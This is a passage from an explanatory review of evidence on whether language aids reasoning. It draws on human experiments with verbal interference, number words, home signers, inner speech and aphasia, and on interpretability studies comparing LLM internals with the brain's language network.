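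To test the idea, the researchers had 16 students watch someone hide a set of keys in a corner. The students then closed their eyes, turned round at least ten times and pointed to where they thought the keys were. With no other task, they used the blue wall and usually pointed to the correct corner. When they had to repeat recorded newspaper articles as they heard them, they used only the shape of the room, as rats do. They chose a corner with the correct wall colour much less often, a drop of about 1.3 standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistic. Repeating a clapped rhythm did not have this effect. In other experiments, people who were repeating speech still noticed and remembered both the colours and the shape of their surroundings, so they seemed to have difficulty combining the two.

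The rhythm task was a weak control, however. The researchers checked that it was as demanding as repeating speech by having students search for a letter on a screen, but only five students did each version. The rhythm task also makes few demands on spatial thinking, and repeating speech might disturb spatial thinking for reasons unrelated to grammar.

Ratliff and Newcombe (2005), in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, looked at both the instructions and the control in the original study. They gave 19 students the original's vague instructions, which said only that they would see something happen and should try to notice it. They told another 19 that they would have to find a hidden object, and gave them a practice trial. In a separate experiment, 16 students pictured a block letter while they searched, and said "yes" or "no" to indicate whether each of its corners was,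 for example, at the top or bottom. The table gives the average number of correct searches out of four. Someone who used only the shape of the room would score about 2.

| Instructions | Competing task | Score without competing task | Score with competing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Repeating speech | 3.32 | 2.68 |
| Clear, with practice | Repeating speech | 3.74 | 3.48 |
| Vague | Picturing a letter | 3.56 | 2.06 |

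With clear instructions, repeating speech made no statistically significant difference. Picturing a letter was more disruptive than repeating speech, but the evidence for that comparison is weak (t = 1.64, borderline even on a one-sided test). The benefit of clear instructions is better established, but it can't be attributed to the wording alone, because the practice trial and a change in task order came with it.

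Later work supports the same conclusion. In *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation*, repeating speech disrupted the search only when the instructions were unclear and the participants had distracting visual information. Meaningless syllables had much the same effect as meaningful prose, which counts against the theory that people use sentences to combine the shape of a space with a landmark. Ratliff and Newcombe also point out that chickens, pigeons, fish and monkeys can combine the two. Many of these animals had long training, but toddlers need none if the room is four times as large. Language is therefore not necessary for combining the two kinds of information. It may still help an adult who doesn't yet know what she will have to remember, since a phrase like "left of the blue wall" is easy to keep in mind.

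### Colours, odd ones out and a wider review

Russian has no single everyday word for blue, only *siniy* for darker blues and *goluboy* for lighter ones. In 2007 Jonathan Winawer and colleagues showed Russian and English speakers three blue squares and asked which of the lower two matched the one above. Russian speakers were faster when one of the lower squares was *siniy* and the other *goluboy*. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) recounts that this advantage disappeared when the Russian speakers had to do a verbal task at the same time. Holding a spatial pattern in mind did not remove it, and English speakers showed no such advantage. The words therefore seem to affect the judgment while people are making it. However, the effect is a modest difference in speed, and English speakers could also tell the blues apart.

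Lupyan's 2009 experiment comes closer to testing reasoning. College students had to pick the odd one out of three objects. Verbal interference made them worse when the choice depended on one feature that is easy to put into words. Zettersten and Lupyan note that a person with a severe naming impairment had shown a similar pattern. To see that cherries and bricks belong together, someone has to attend to their colour and ignore that one is fruit and the other building material. Silently saying "red" may help them keep their attention on colour.

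Verbal interference shows how people normally do a task, but they may have another way that they seldom use. Worse performance under interference therefore doesn't prove that the task requires language, whatever control task is used.

Individual studies of verbal interference are also small, but in 2023 Johanne Nedergaard, Mikkel Wallentin and Lupyan published a systematic review of 101 of them. They concluded that inner language probably helps people remember and categorise things that have ready names, do mental arithmetic and remind themselves what to do next. They found less evidence that it helps people combine information from different senses, reason about detailed visual material or work out what others are thinking. That pattern fits the failed attempts to show that people need language to find the keys.

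### Exact number with and without number words

The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. When Peter Gordon tested a small group of them, he took three of their words to mean roughly "one", "two" and "many". In 2004 he reported that they matched quantities accurately up to about three and made more and more errors above that. He concluded that people without number words cannot represent larger quantities exactly.

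In 2008, Michael Frank and several colleagues found that even the Pirahã word for "one" had no exact meaning, since speakers also used it for several things. They then asked 14 Pirahã adults to match sets of objects with the same number of balloons. When the participants could see a row of spools of thread and put a balloon beside each one, they were almost always right, even with as many as ten spools. They made errors when the experimenter hid the row or dropped nuts one at a time into a can.

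To match a visible row of spools, a person puts one balloon next to each spool. She doesn't need to know that there are seven. If the objects are nuts hidden in a can, she can't pair them with balloons, so she needs something in memory that stands for the whole quantity. An English speaker counts the nuts and remembers the word "seven", which distinguishes the quantity from six and eight. She can then count out balloons until she reaches seven.

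Someone without such a word has to estimate. Suppose her estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 per cent of the true number. For 5 nuts, the standard deviation is 0.75, and rounding her estimate gives the right answer about half the time. For 10 nuts, it is 1.5, and she is right only about a quarter of the time, though she would still almost never confuse 5 nuts with 10.

Simple matching may not be quite so independent of number words. In 2012 Caleb Everett and Keren Madora reported that Pirahã adults in another village made errors even when they could see the objects. Everett and Madora suggested that people in the village Frank's team studied had done better because Madora had earlier taught some of them invented number words. If they are right, people without number words may be able to match one to one but be less likely to think of doing so, or to care whether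 the result is exact.

The Pirahã differ from American students in much more than vocabulary, since they also have little schooling and little reason to count. Frank and colleagues addressed this in another 2012 study by giving English speakers similar tasks while blocking their use of words. The English speakers could still match objects one to one, but on the harder tasks they made errors like those of the Pirahã. They had used numbers all their lives, so neither schooling nor culture can explain their errors. Blocking words seemed to hurt performance most while people were first taking in the quantity, when they would normally have counted.

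Spelke and Tsivkin (2001), in *Language and number*, taught Russian–English bilingual students new sums and facts in one language and tested them in both. The students retrieved exact numbers more efficiently in the language they had learned them in, but the language of testing made no difference for approximate numbers or facts without numbers. This suggests that people store exact number facts partly in words. Differences in general ability are unlikely to explain the result, because each student's performance was compared across both languages.

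Number words can be useful without a full language around them. Hyde et al. (2010) studied a deaf 13-year-old who had had very little language since infancy but had learned number words, though not many spatial terms. The child did well on exact and approximate number tasks. On navigation tests, the child could use either the shape of a room or a landmark but did badly when the task required both. This result supports Hermer-Vazquez and her colleagues' account more than the later interference experiments do, although it comes from a single case and other effects of the child's isolation could explain it. The contrast between number and space in the same child is more informative than the navigation result alone, because a general shortage of language would not obviously produce it.

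### Growing up with little language

Home signers are deaf people who grow up without a sign language and invent gestures to communicate with the hearing people around them. Studying them is a much stronger test than experiments that block words for a few minutes, but they differ from other people in so many ways that it is hard to be sure what causes the results.

In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied four adult home signers in Nicaragua. They lived in a society that uses numbers, and they earned money and could handle it. But when they used their fingers to communicate a number above three, they often held up slightly too many or too few. They also made errors when matching sets of more than three objects, even with the objects in view. Hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school did better, so lack of schooling is probably not the main cause of the errors. Lupyan and colleagues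 cite this study in arguing that number words are inherited discoveries.

The comparison with unschooled hearing adults doesn't control for social contact. A hearing market trader without schooling has spent years counting aloud with others and being corrected, while a home signer lacks both the number words and most of that correction. Learning a counting routine from other people may matter as much as having the words, and people usually acquire both together.

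False-belief tasks measure whether people understand that someone else can be mistaken. In a typical task, someone puts a toy in a basket and leaves, and someone else moves it to a box. The participant has to realise that the first person will look in the basket. In 2009, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported how signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language did on such tasks. The language began when deaf children came together at an expanded school and turned their home signs into a shared language, which later children made richer. Adults who had learned only the early form did worse than younger people who had learned the later one, even when the tasks used very little language. The older group had fewer verbs for thinking and knowing, despite having more experience of life.

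When Pyers and Senghas retested the older signers about two years later, the signers' performance and their use of those verbs had both improved. Such a change is unusual in adults, and it makes a permanent deficit from childhood unlikely. But the older signers had also spent more time with younger ones in the meantime. New verbs, more conversation and more explanation of what people think came at about the same time, so the study can't separate their effects.

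Lupyan and colleagues cite a study by Deanna Gagne and Marie Coppola, which found that adult home signers had trouble understanding false beliefs despite seeing social interaction all their lives. Watching people is apparently not enough to learn this ability. Adults who lose language after a stroke don't show pronounced problems of this kind. Lupyan and colleagues infer that language may help people learn to understand false beliefs without being needed each time they do so. If so, verbal interference is the wrong way to test language's role in this ability, because it blocks words in adults who have already learned it.

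Words for spatial relations may have a similar effect. In 2013 Dedre Gentner and colleagues compared Turkish children who used home signs with hearing children. Each child saw where a card was in a three-level box, then had to find the matching card in an identical box. The home signers, who had no regular gestures for relations such as "top" or "middle", did worse. A child who can think of both places as "the middle one" can ignore everything else about the boxes. Here too, the home signers had missed a great deal of conversation as well as the words.

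### Adults with little inner speech

Some people know a language well but rarely or never talk to themselves silently. Studying them can help separate the benefits of having learned a language from those of thinking in sentences. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) call the absence of inner speech anendophasia. They started with 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire about how they think, and recruited 46 who reported little inner speech and 47 who reported a lot. The groups were similar in age and education.

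In a memory task, participants saw five written words one after another and typed them out in order. With ordinary words, people with a lot of inner speech put an average of 4.19 in the right place and the others 3.69. In another task, participants saw two pictures and judged whether their names rhymed. For pairs whose names are also spelled alike, such as "bone" and "cone", people with a lot of inner speech scored 92 per cent and the others 84 per cent. The two groups did not differ reliably in speed.

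Neither difference appeared among people who said they had talked aloud during the tasks. Someone who can't easily hear "bone" and "cone" in her head can say them aloud instead. This supports the idea that speech itself helps people do these tasks, although participants chose whether to talk, and the study was too small to measure such interactions precisely.

Two other tasks showed no reliable difference between the groups. In one, participants alternated between adding 3 and subtracting 3, sometimes with no symbol to remind them which came next. Earlier experiments had found that verbal interference disrupts this kind of switching. In this study, without a reminder, people with little inner speech were right 93 per cent of the time and the others 95 per cent. Those with little inner speech may have learned another way to keep track, which would not show up in interference experiments. In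 the final task, participants judged whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical. Both groups were slower to tell two cats apart than a cat and a dog, by a similar amount.

Equal scores don't prove equal ability, because the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations and could easily have missed a small one. Nedergaard and Lupyan also did not register their predictions in advance, and people can be wrong about how much inner speech they have. Still, if frequent inner speech were necessary for complex thought, people who report very little of it should have had more trouble than they did. They had about as much education as the other group, and two of them had a doctorate, law or medical degree.

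### Specific gains or a general rise

Experiments show that language helps people with particular tasks rather than raising their reasoning ability in general. If the effect were general, blocking words should make people worse at almost any demanding task, and people who rarely talk to themselves should be poorer thinkers across the board. Words help people learn a category that depends on a nameable feature, attend to that feature, and remember exact quantities and the order of words. They are much less important for matching visible objects one to one or for using a blue wall as a landmark to find keys. Words can also interfere, as when describing a face makes it harder to recognise later.

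The selective pattern partly reflects how psychologists design experiments. Most of these studies test a few narrow skills, and none gives people a broad test of reasoning with and without language. Some of the skills are also useful almost everywhere. A doctor comparing symptoms and a mechanic listening to an engine both need to pick out one feature and ignore the rest, and Lupyan and colleagues argue that this ability underlies much of abstract reasoning. Many specific gains could therefore add up to a broad one over a lifetime, especially since each new word can make the next idea easier to learn. Home signers come closest to showing this, because different studies find that they have trouble with number, false belief and spatial relations. But they are also the group in which the effects of language are hardest to separate from those of schooling and social contact.

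The human evidence therefore supports the premise that language amplifies thought, in the sense that it helps with particular kinds of task. It does not establish that language produces general reasoning in people, so it gives little reason to expect general reasoning from a machine just because it has learned a language. The evidence does support narrower predictions, such as that number words should help a machine most when it has to keep track of an exact amount it can no longer inspect.

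## Whether language and reasoning separate in brains and in models

An experiment that blocks words for a few minutes leaves a person's knowledge of language intact, but a stroke can permanently destroy most of it. People with global aphasia, the most severe form of aphasia (loss of language through brain damage), can produce and understand at most a small set of words. If people reason in sentences, these patients should have lost much of their ability to reason.

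### What a double dissociation can prove

A patient who can't follow sentences but can still do sums shows that a person can lose one ability and keep the other, but this may only be because sums are easier. Suppose both tasks draw on one mental resource, and that sentences need at least 6 units of it and sums at least 4. A patient left with 5 units after brain damage could do sums but couldn't follow sentences. No amount of damage to this resource could produce the opposite patient, who follows sentences but can't do sums. When researchers find patients of both kinds, they have a double dissociation, which rules out a single shared resource of this sort.

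A double dissociation does not prove that the brain has two separate modules. As *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) notes, David Plaut and Tim Shallice showed in 1993 that different degrees of damage to an artificial neural network can produce a double dissociation even when the network has no separate modules. A double dissociation in adults also does not show how the two abilities developed.

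Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue that language and thought are doubly dissociated. Some people with severe aphasia can still solve mathematical problems, plan, reason about causes, find their way around and work out what someone else believes, which shows that adults can reason without language. Other people, including some with Williams syndrome, schizophrenia or brain injuries, have impaired thinking even though their language is largely intact, so having language does not guarantee good reasoning.

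### Three men who could calculate

*Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) describes three men in their fifties with extensive damage to the left side of the brain. All three could match most single words to pictures, but none could build a sentence. They did no better than chance when choosing which of two pictures matched a spoken sentence such as "The lion killed the man". The table shows some of their scores.

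| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding spoken sentences (out of 100, chance 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Naming pictures aloud (out of 60) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Addition (out of 20) | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Subtraction (out of 20) | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Multiplication (out of 20) | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Division (out of 20) | 19 | 11 | 16 |
| Subtraction with the numbers in either order (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
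| Sums with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

Some of the sums were structured like the sentences the men couldn't understand. The numbers swap roles between 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, as the man and the lion do in the sentences. S.A. got all 40 of these subtractions right. Brackets work rather like a clause inside a sentence. The answer to 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24. Between them, the three men gave 52 wrong answers to the bracketed sums, and only 7 came from working left to right.

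S.A. and S.O. also had trouble with number words. S.A. matched only 46 per cent of the spoken numbers between 20 and 100 to the correct digits, but he made no mistakes when using digits to count out or label small quantities. An adult can therefore keep track of an exact quantity with a written 7 instead of the word "seven". Fedorenko and colleagues likewise point out that a symbol need not be a word. But other people invented the digits and taught them to these men, so this is not evidence against the inheritance role of language.

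The men could write down intermediate steps, which may have replaced some of what inner speech does for other people. S.O. could still recognise most ungrammatical written sentences, so he had kept some of his grammar. Varley and colleagues limit their conclusion to adults, and accept that number words and grammar may help children learn mathematics.

Xie and Alanwar report that other patients with severe aphasia can still do algebra and understand other minds. Such cases are not typical. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia*, published in 2026, reports that a high proportion of people with aphasia may have substantial difficulty with numbers. But a few people who calculate well without grammar are enough to show that adults don't need grammar to calculate. Patients who calculate badly are harder to interpret, because a stroke often damages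 several abilities at once.

The 2026 review *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* describes a study comparing 14 people with logopenic aphasia, a language disorder that worsens over time, with 28 healthy people. The patients were worst at calculation, and their overall difficulty with numbers remained after the researchers adjusted for language ability. Their language loss therefore doesn't fully explain their trouble with numbers, although the study was small and the disease can spread beyond the brain's language areas.

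### What the language network does while people reason

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow and oxygen in the brain as a sign of neural activity. To find a person's language network, researchers scan her while she reads sentences and lists of invented words such as "blunker". The areas that respond more to the sentences are her language network. She then does sums or logic problems while the researchers measure activity in those areas. Researchers need to find the network separately in each person because some areas involved in reasoning lie very close to it.

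Fedorenko and colleagues report that the language network shows little activity when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, perform memory tasks, read computer code or think about other people's beliefs. These tasks rely mostly on other brain areas. The multiple demand network responds to many kinds of difficult problem, and another set of areas responds when people think about what others believe or want.

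More recent evidence mostly supports a separation between language and reasoning in the brain. In the 2025 study *Animacy semantic network supports causal inferences about illness*, people read pairs of sentences, and in some pairs the first event caused the second. The language network responded more strongly to the unconnected pairs, so it probably does not make the causal inference, even when people infer the cause from text. *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025) used brain injuries to trace both kinds of reasoning to the right frontal lobe, whereas most people's language network is on the left.

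*Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* (2025) reports evidence against a separation in the brain. People who had grown up with sign language did a reasoning task in a scanner, and the active areas included several left-hemisphere language areas. But the study identifies these areas by anatomy, so some of that activity could come from a neighbouring reasoning area.

Low activity in the language network doesn't prove that words contribute nothing. A person who silently thinks "red" once and then sorts objects by colour may get help from the word, but the activity it causes in the language network could be too brief for a scanner to detect.

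### Patients whose reasoning suffers

*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) looked for the average effect of aphasia in larger groups. It compared 37 people who had aphasia after a left-hemisphere stroke with 23 who had normal language after a similar stroke. In one test, the patients arranged pictures into a story, such as the stages of cooking a meal. The people with aphasia scored 35 per cent on average and the others 61 per cent. In another test, which needs less reasoning, they had to spot what was missing from a drawing, and the average scores were 49 and 69 per cent. After adjusting for age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the damaged area, only the difference on the story test was statistically significant.

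This evidence is weaker than it first appears. People with aphasia had trouble with both tests, with a raw gap of 26 points on the story test and almost 20 on the other. By the test manual's standards, 5 of the 37 were clearly impaired at ordering the pictures and 7 at spotting the missing part, the opposite of what we would expect if language matters more for reasoning. The damaged area was also more than four times as large in the people with aphasia, and a statistical adjustment may not fully correct for such a large difference. The correlation between understanding speech and the story scores was only 0.27, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation.

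An earlier study by Baldo's group provides better evidence. According to the review *Inner Speech*, it tested 107 patients with left-hemisphere strokes on Raven's matrices, in which a person chooses the piece that completes a pattern. Those with aphasia did worse, especially on puzzles that require working out how shapes are related rather than just matching them by eye. Poor scores on the relational puzzles were associated with damage to the left temporal lobe, which contains part of the language network. Because the same people did both kinds of puzzle, general ill health is an unlikely explanation, but the strokes may also have damaged nearby areas important for reasoning.

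Baldo and colleagues also describe Chelsea, a deaf woman who first encountered language at 32 and learned only a limited amount. She did well on many visual tasks but had much more trouble with Raven's matrices and the story test. Her brain had no known injury, so a stroke that spread into reasoning areas can't explain her results. But she had also missed decades of schooling and conversation.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Varley's patients show that adults can calculate without grammar, whereas the group studies suggest that aphasia makes some reasoning harder on average. Language-augmented cognition requires only that language helps with reasoning, and Fedorenko and colleagues themselves describe the evidence on that question as complex and controversial.

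### Skills that may need language only at first

Lupyan and colleagues offer another way to reconcile the evidence. Handling sounds and grammar becomes highly specialised with practice, so an adult's brain may do it separately from reasoning even if language helped the reasoning develop. They add that separate systems can still influence each other. Vision isn't linguistic, for example, but hearing a word can make people see an object they would otherwise miss.

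Fedorenko and colleagues doubt that language builds reasoning in this way. They cite evidence that in young children the language network is already separate from the systems for thinking, and point out that deaf children who go years without language can still learn mathematics and reason about relations. But the language network has been shown to be selective only from about age four, when most children have been talking for years, and Fedorenko and colleagues list what these areas do in toddlers as an open question. They also accept that language deprivation delays some kinds of reasoning. The delays fit Lupyan's account, but they would also occur if language only gave children information about the world.

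Studying more adults like Varley's patients can't settle this, because both sides expect such patients to exist. A better test would change the words children know without changing what else they learn. Researchers could randomly assign toddlers to play games with a three-level box, with or without the words "top", "middle" and "bottom". Months later, they could test the children on new boxes, both with and without a verbal task to keep them busy. If the children who learned the words did no better, the words had no lasting effect. If they did better even during the verbal task, language had helped them build a skill they could now use without it. If they did better only without the verbal task, they were still relying on language.

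The best evidence in adults would come from briefly disrupting the language network with magnetic stimulation while people solved relational puzzles, then disrupting a neighbouring area for comparison. This would avoid the large, uneven injuries that make stroke studies hard to interpret.

### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, apply the brain's separation of language and thought to LLMs by distinguishing formal from functional competence. Formal competence includes knowing that "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" needs "are" even though "bedroom" is singular, while functional competence includes knowing that a bedroom is an odd place to keep twelve dogs. They divide functional competence into formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding people.

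Mahowald and colleagues warn against assuming that a fluent speaker must also think well, and against assuming that a model that reasons badly must be a bad model of language. In 2023 and 2024, they judged that LLMs had close to human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. That was a reasonable description of the models of the time, but it is now mostly out of date, since LLMs reason well across many fields. Mahowald and colleagues had allowed for such progress, because people put so much of their knowledge and reasoning into words that a model can learn a lot of it from text.

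Lupyan and colleagues accept that matching a verb to its subject and diagnosing a patient are different tasks, and that an LLM probably uses different mechanisms for them. But they argue that the diagnosis still depends on language, because the model learned medicine from text.

Benjamin Riley's essay for The Verge, "Large Language Mistake", goes further. It takes Fedorenko and colleagues' findings to mean that LLMs only imitate communication and do not carry out "the separate and distinct cognitive process of thinking and reasoning". This conclusion depends on the premise that a network trained on language can learn only what the language network does in a brain. The brain studies provide no evidence for that premise. They show which areas are active when people reason, but the people who wrote an LLM's training data used those areas too, so a model could learn reasoning from their text.

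The blogger rollofthedice2 makes a similar reply in *The Larger Language Mistake*. Fedorenko and colleagues say that language "reflects" the sophistication of human thought, and the blogger argues that a reflection contains information about what it reflects. Text can therefore contain information about reasoning even if language and reasoning are separate in the brain. This argument doesn't show that a network learns that information.

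Riley also argues that a person who loses language can still think and fall in love, whereas an LLM without language has nothing left. This is true of a model trained only on text, but it describes the source of the model's abilities rather than the abilities themselves. Riley's point about tacit knowledge is stronger. People can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how, so text may leave out part of the skill. That would limit what an LLM can learn about cycling, but it wouldn't stop the LLM from reasoning about a contract.

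### Looking for a language network in LLMs

Researchers can switch off any part of a model, which is called ablation, while neuroscientists have to rely on damage from strokes. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used the procedure neuroscientists use to find the language network in people. They gave 18 LLMs sentences and lists of invented words, identified the units that best distinguished the two, and set those units to zero. This reduced the models' performance on language tasks more than switching off the same number of other units did.

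Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, think the result may arise because some units in an LLM have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. A search for large differences is likely to pick out these outliers, and changing them can ruin a model whatever their function. Switching off randomly chosen units would not reveal this problem, because a random sample would contain few outliers.

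Similar searches have had mixed success. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that removing the 1 per cent of units most responsive to a grammatical pattern lowered scores on grammar tests by 7.6 per cent on average, compared with 1.7 per cent for random units. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) describes a search for units used in mathematics or in reasoning about other people's beliefs, in 11 LLMs and 5 models that also process images. Removing the supposed mathematics units often harmed reasoning about beliefs more than removing the supposed belief units did. The method therefore seems more reliable for finding units involved in grammar than for finding those involved in mathematics or reasoning about beliefs.

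Hanna and colleagues looked instead for circuits, the smallest sets of connections that let a model do a particular task. They compared five formal and five functional tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In one formal task, the model read "The keys on the cabinet" and had to prefer "are" to "is". To test a circuit, the researchers replaced the activity everywhere else in the model with activity from a run on "The key on the cabinet". They measured how much of the model's performance survived with this formula:

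F = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (full model's score − corrupted score)

The score here is the probability of a plural verb minus that of a singular one. For example, if the full model scores 0.8, the corrupted run −0.6 and the circuit 0.6, then F is (0.6 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.86. Hanna and colleagues required F to be at least 0.85. A typical circuit needed only a few per cent of the model's connections.

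Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for different formal tasks share few connections. They should share many if models had a single language network. The study measured overlap by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them, so two circuits of 100 connections that share 20 have an overlap of 20 / 180, or 0.11. The median overlap was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, and 0.11 both for pairs of functional tasks and for pairs with one task of each kind.

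Another measure gave some support for a division. When the researchers used the circuit for one task to do another, circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and circuits for functional tasks did better on other functional tasks. The two results don't conflict, because circuits that share few connections can still do similar work. But the functional tasks were simple, such as naming the capital of France, so they provide little evidence about where a model does harder reasoning.

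### How models come to resemble the language network

Researchers can also compare models with brains directly by recording people's brain activity as they read or listen and testing how well a model's internal vectors for the same words predict it. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues that followed this match through training. The match improved first, then formal competence, and functional competence last. The 2026 study also found that the models began to predict activity in the left hemisphere better than in the right at about the point when they acquired formal competence, after around 10 billion tokens. This change did not coincide with progress in arithmetic.

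A language model's match to brain recordings may contribute to its linguistic ability. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained a model to match the recordings less well while preserving its ability to predict text. It did worse on tests of linguistic ability than a comparison model that had kept its match.

These results suggest that LLMs resemble brains most clearly in language processing, and that reasoning develops later in training. This order fits the distinction between formal and functional competence, but it doesn't show that the two use separate parts of the network, because grammar might just be easier to learn from text.

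### Concepts that several languages share

If an LLM reasoned in the words of one language, changing a question's language should change how the model works out the answer. Xie and Alanwar report that the middle layers of language models represent sentences with the same meaning similarly, even across languages. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports that damaging a core shared by several languages disrupted the models in all of them, while damaging parts specific to one language had smaller and more selective effects.

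A shared core need not be separate from language. The damage also made the models worse at predicting activity in people's language areas, and the human language network responds similarly to different languages. The core may therefore contain both what languages have in common and nonlinguistic concepts.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, examined the concepts a model uses on the way to an answer. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they found a direction in its internal vectors that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. They call the tool the Jacobian lens, because it averages a matrix of derivatives, or Jacobian, over many texts:

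J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the vector at some layer, and h_final is the vector from which the model produces its next word. J measures how a small change in h tends to affect the model's output.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Swaps like this worked for 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English word "big", and replacing it with "long" changed the model's answer to the Chinese word for "long".

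The experiment shows that the same internal state can guide answers in a language other than the one in which the lens displays it. This does not establish that the model thinks in English, because the lens can display only single items from the model's vocabulary. It would therefore display a concept as a word even if the model did not represent it as one.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. The model still wrote fluently and could judge whether sentences were grammatical, but with the strongest version of the treatment, its accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero. This resembles a person who speaks well but reasons badly. However, the treatment did not entirely separate language from thought, since it hardly affected performance on multiple-choice exam questions but impaired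 translation and sonnet writing. The researchers distinguish instead between automatic and flexible processing, which fits their results better.

### Why damaged models are hard to compare with patients

To complete a double dissociation, Gurnee and colleagues would need a model that reasons well but has lost its language, and such a model would be hard to recognise. Varley's patients read and wrote digits and got help from gestures, so they could show what they knew without sentences. A text-only LLM receives every question and gives every answer in tokens. If damage stops it from reading or writing them, it fails the arithmetic test even if the part that calculates is unharmed. Testing it with only digits helps a little, but it still has to use the same machinery to predict the next token.

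Researchers could avoid this problem by reading answers from the model's internal vectors. If a damaged model wrote gibberish after a two-step question, but a tool like the Jacobian lens still showed "spider" and then "8", that would be good evidence that the reasoning had survived. However, the tool would have to work without the damaged parts, and the Jacobian lens may not, because it identifies concepts by their effect on the model's output.

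The injuries also differ. A stroke damages the region that a blocked artery supplied, whereas researchers can remove individual units scattered across a model. Varley's patients had at least three years to adapt, but researchers often test a damaged model without retraining it. A damaged model may therefore look worse than a patient with a comparable loss.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether damaged models make the same kinds of mistakes as people with aphasia. Attention heads are the parts of a model that combine information from different words. A model can lose most of them with little effect, but damage to a handful of critical neurons can reduce its output to repetitive noise. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, the models' pattern of errors did not match that of people with aphasia, which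 suggests that the symptoms of aphasia come from how the human brain is organised rather than from the structure of language.

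## What people born blind and text-trained models learn about the perceptible world

For most people, the word "lemon" calls up a colour, a smell and the sting of the juice, as well as other words. A model trained on text alone can learn only how "lemon" relates to thousands of other words, such as "yellow", "sour" and "squeeze". If those relations leave out much of what people know, the inheritance role will work less well in an LLM than in a person.

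Casto, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) propose in *What does it mean to understand language?* that people understand language deeply only when the brain's language system passes information to other regions, including those for perception and movement. Visual areas become active when people process words for colour or movement. But as *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* notes, much of this evidence is correlational, so the activity may be a by-product of understanding.

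People born blind offer a more direct test, because what they know about colour must come largely from language. They are still an imperfect comparison for a text-trained model, because they can touch, hear and act, and they learned their words in conversation.

### Sorting animals without having seen them

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They calculated how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' results. They also measured how easily sighted people could name their piles, using D, the index that Zettersten and Lupyan used for colour names.

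| Sorted by | Ease of naming (D) | Blind group with sighted group | Blind individuals with sighted group | Sighted individuals with sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds, for example, can work out that they have feathers. Blind people agreed with sighted people least about colour, although it was the easiest feature to name. If they had learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known most about colour. It is hard to infer colour from the kind of animal, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

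The blind participants' mistakes support this explanation. Half of them said that hippos have fur, which is a sensible guess about a mammal. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 63 per cent chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Most sighted people chose the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and legs. Inference worked better than sight in one case, where blind participants were more likely than sighted ones to say, correctly, that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily.

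Averages make blind and sighted people look more alike than they are as individuals. When participants ranked animals by size, the two groups' average rankings were nearly identical. But when each person's ranking was compared with those of a separate sighted group, agreement scores averaged 50 per cent for blind participants and 81 per cent for sighted participants. Both groups knew that elephants are bigger than cows, but only sighted participants consistently ranked bears above cows.

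### Knowing why things have their colours

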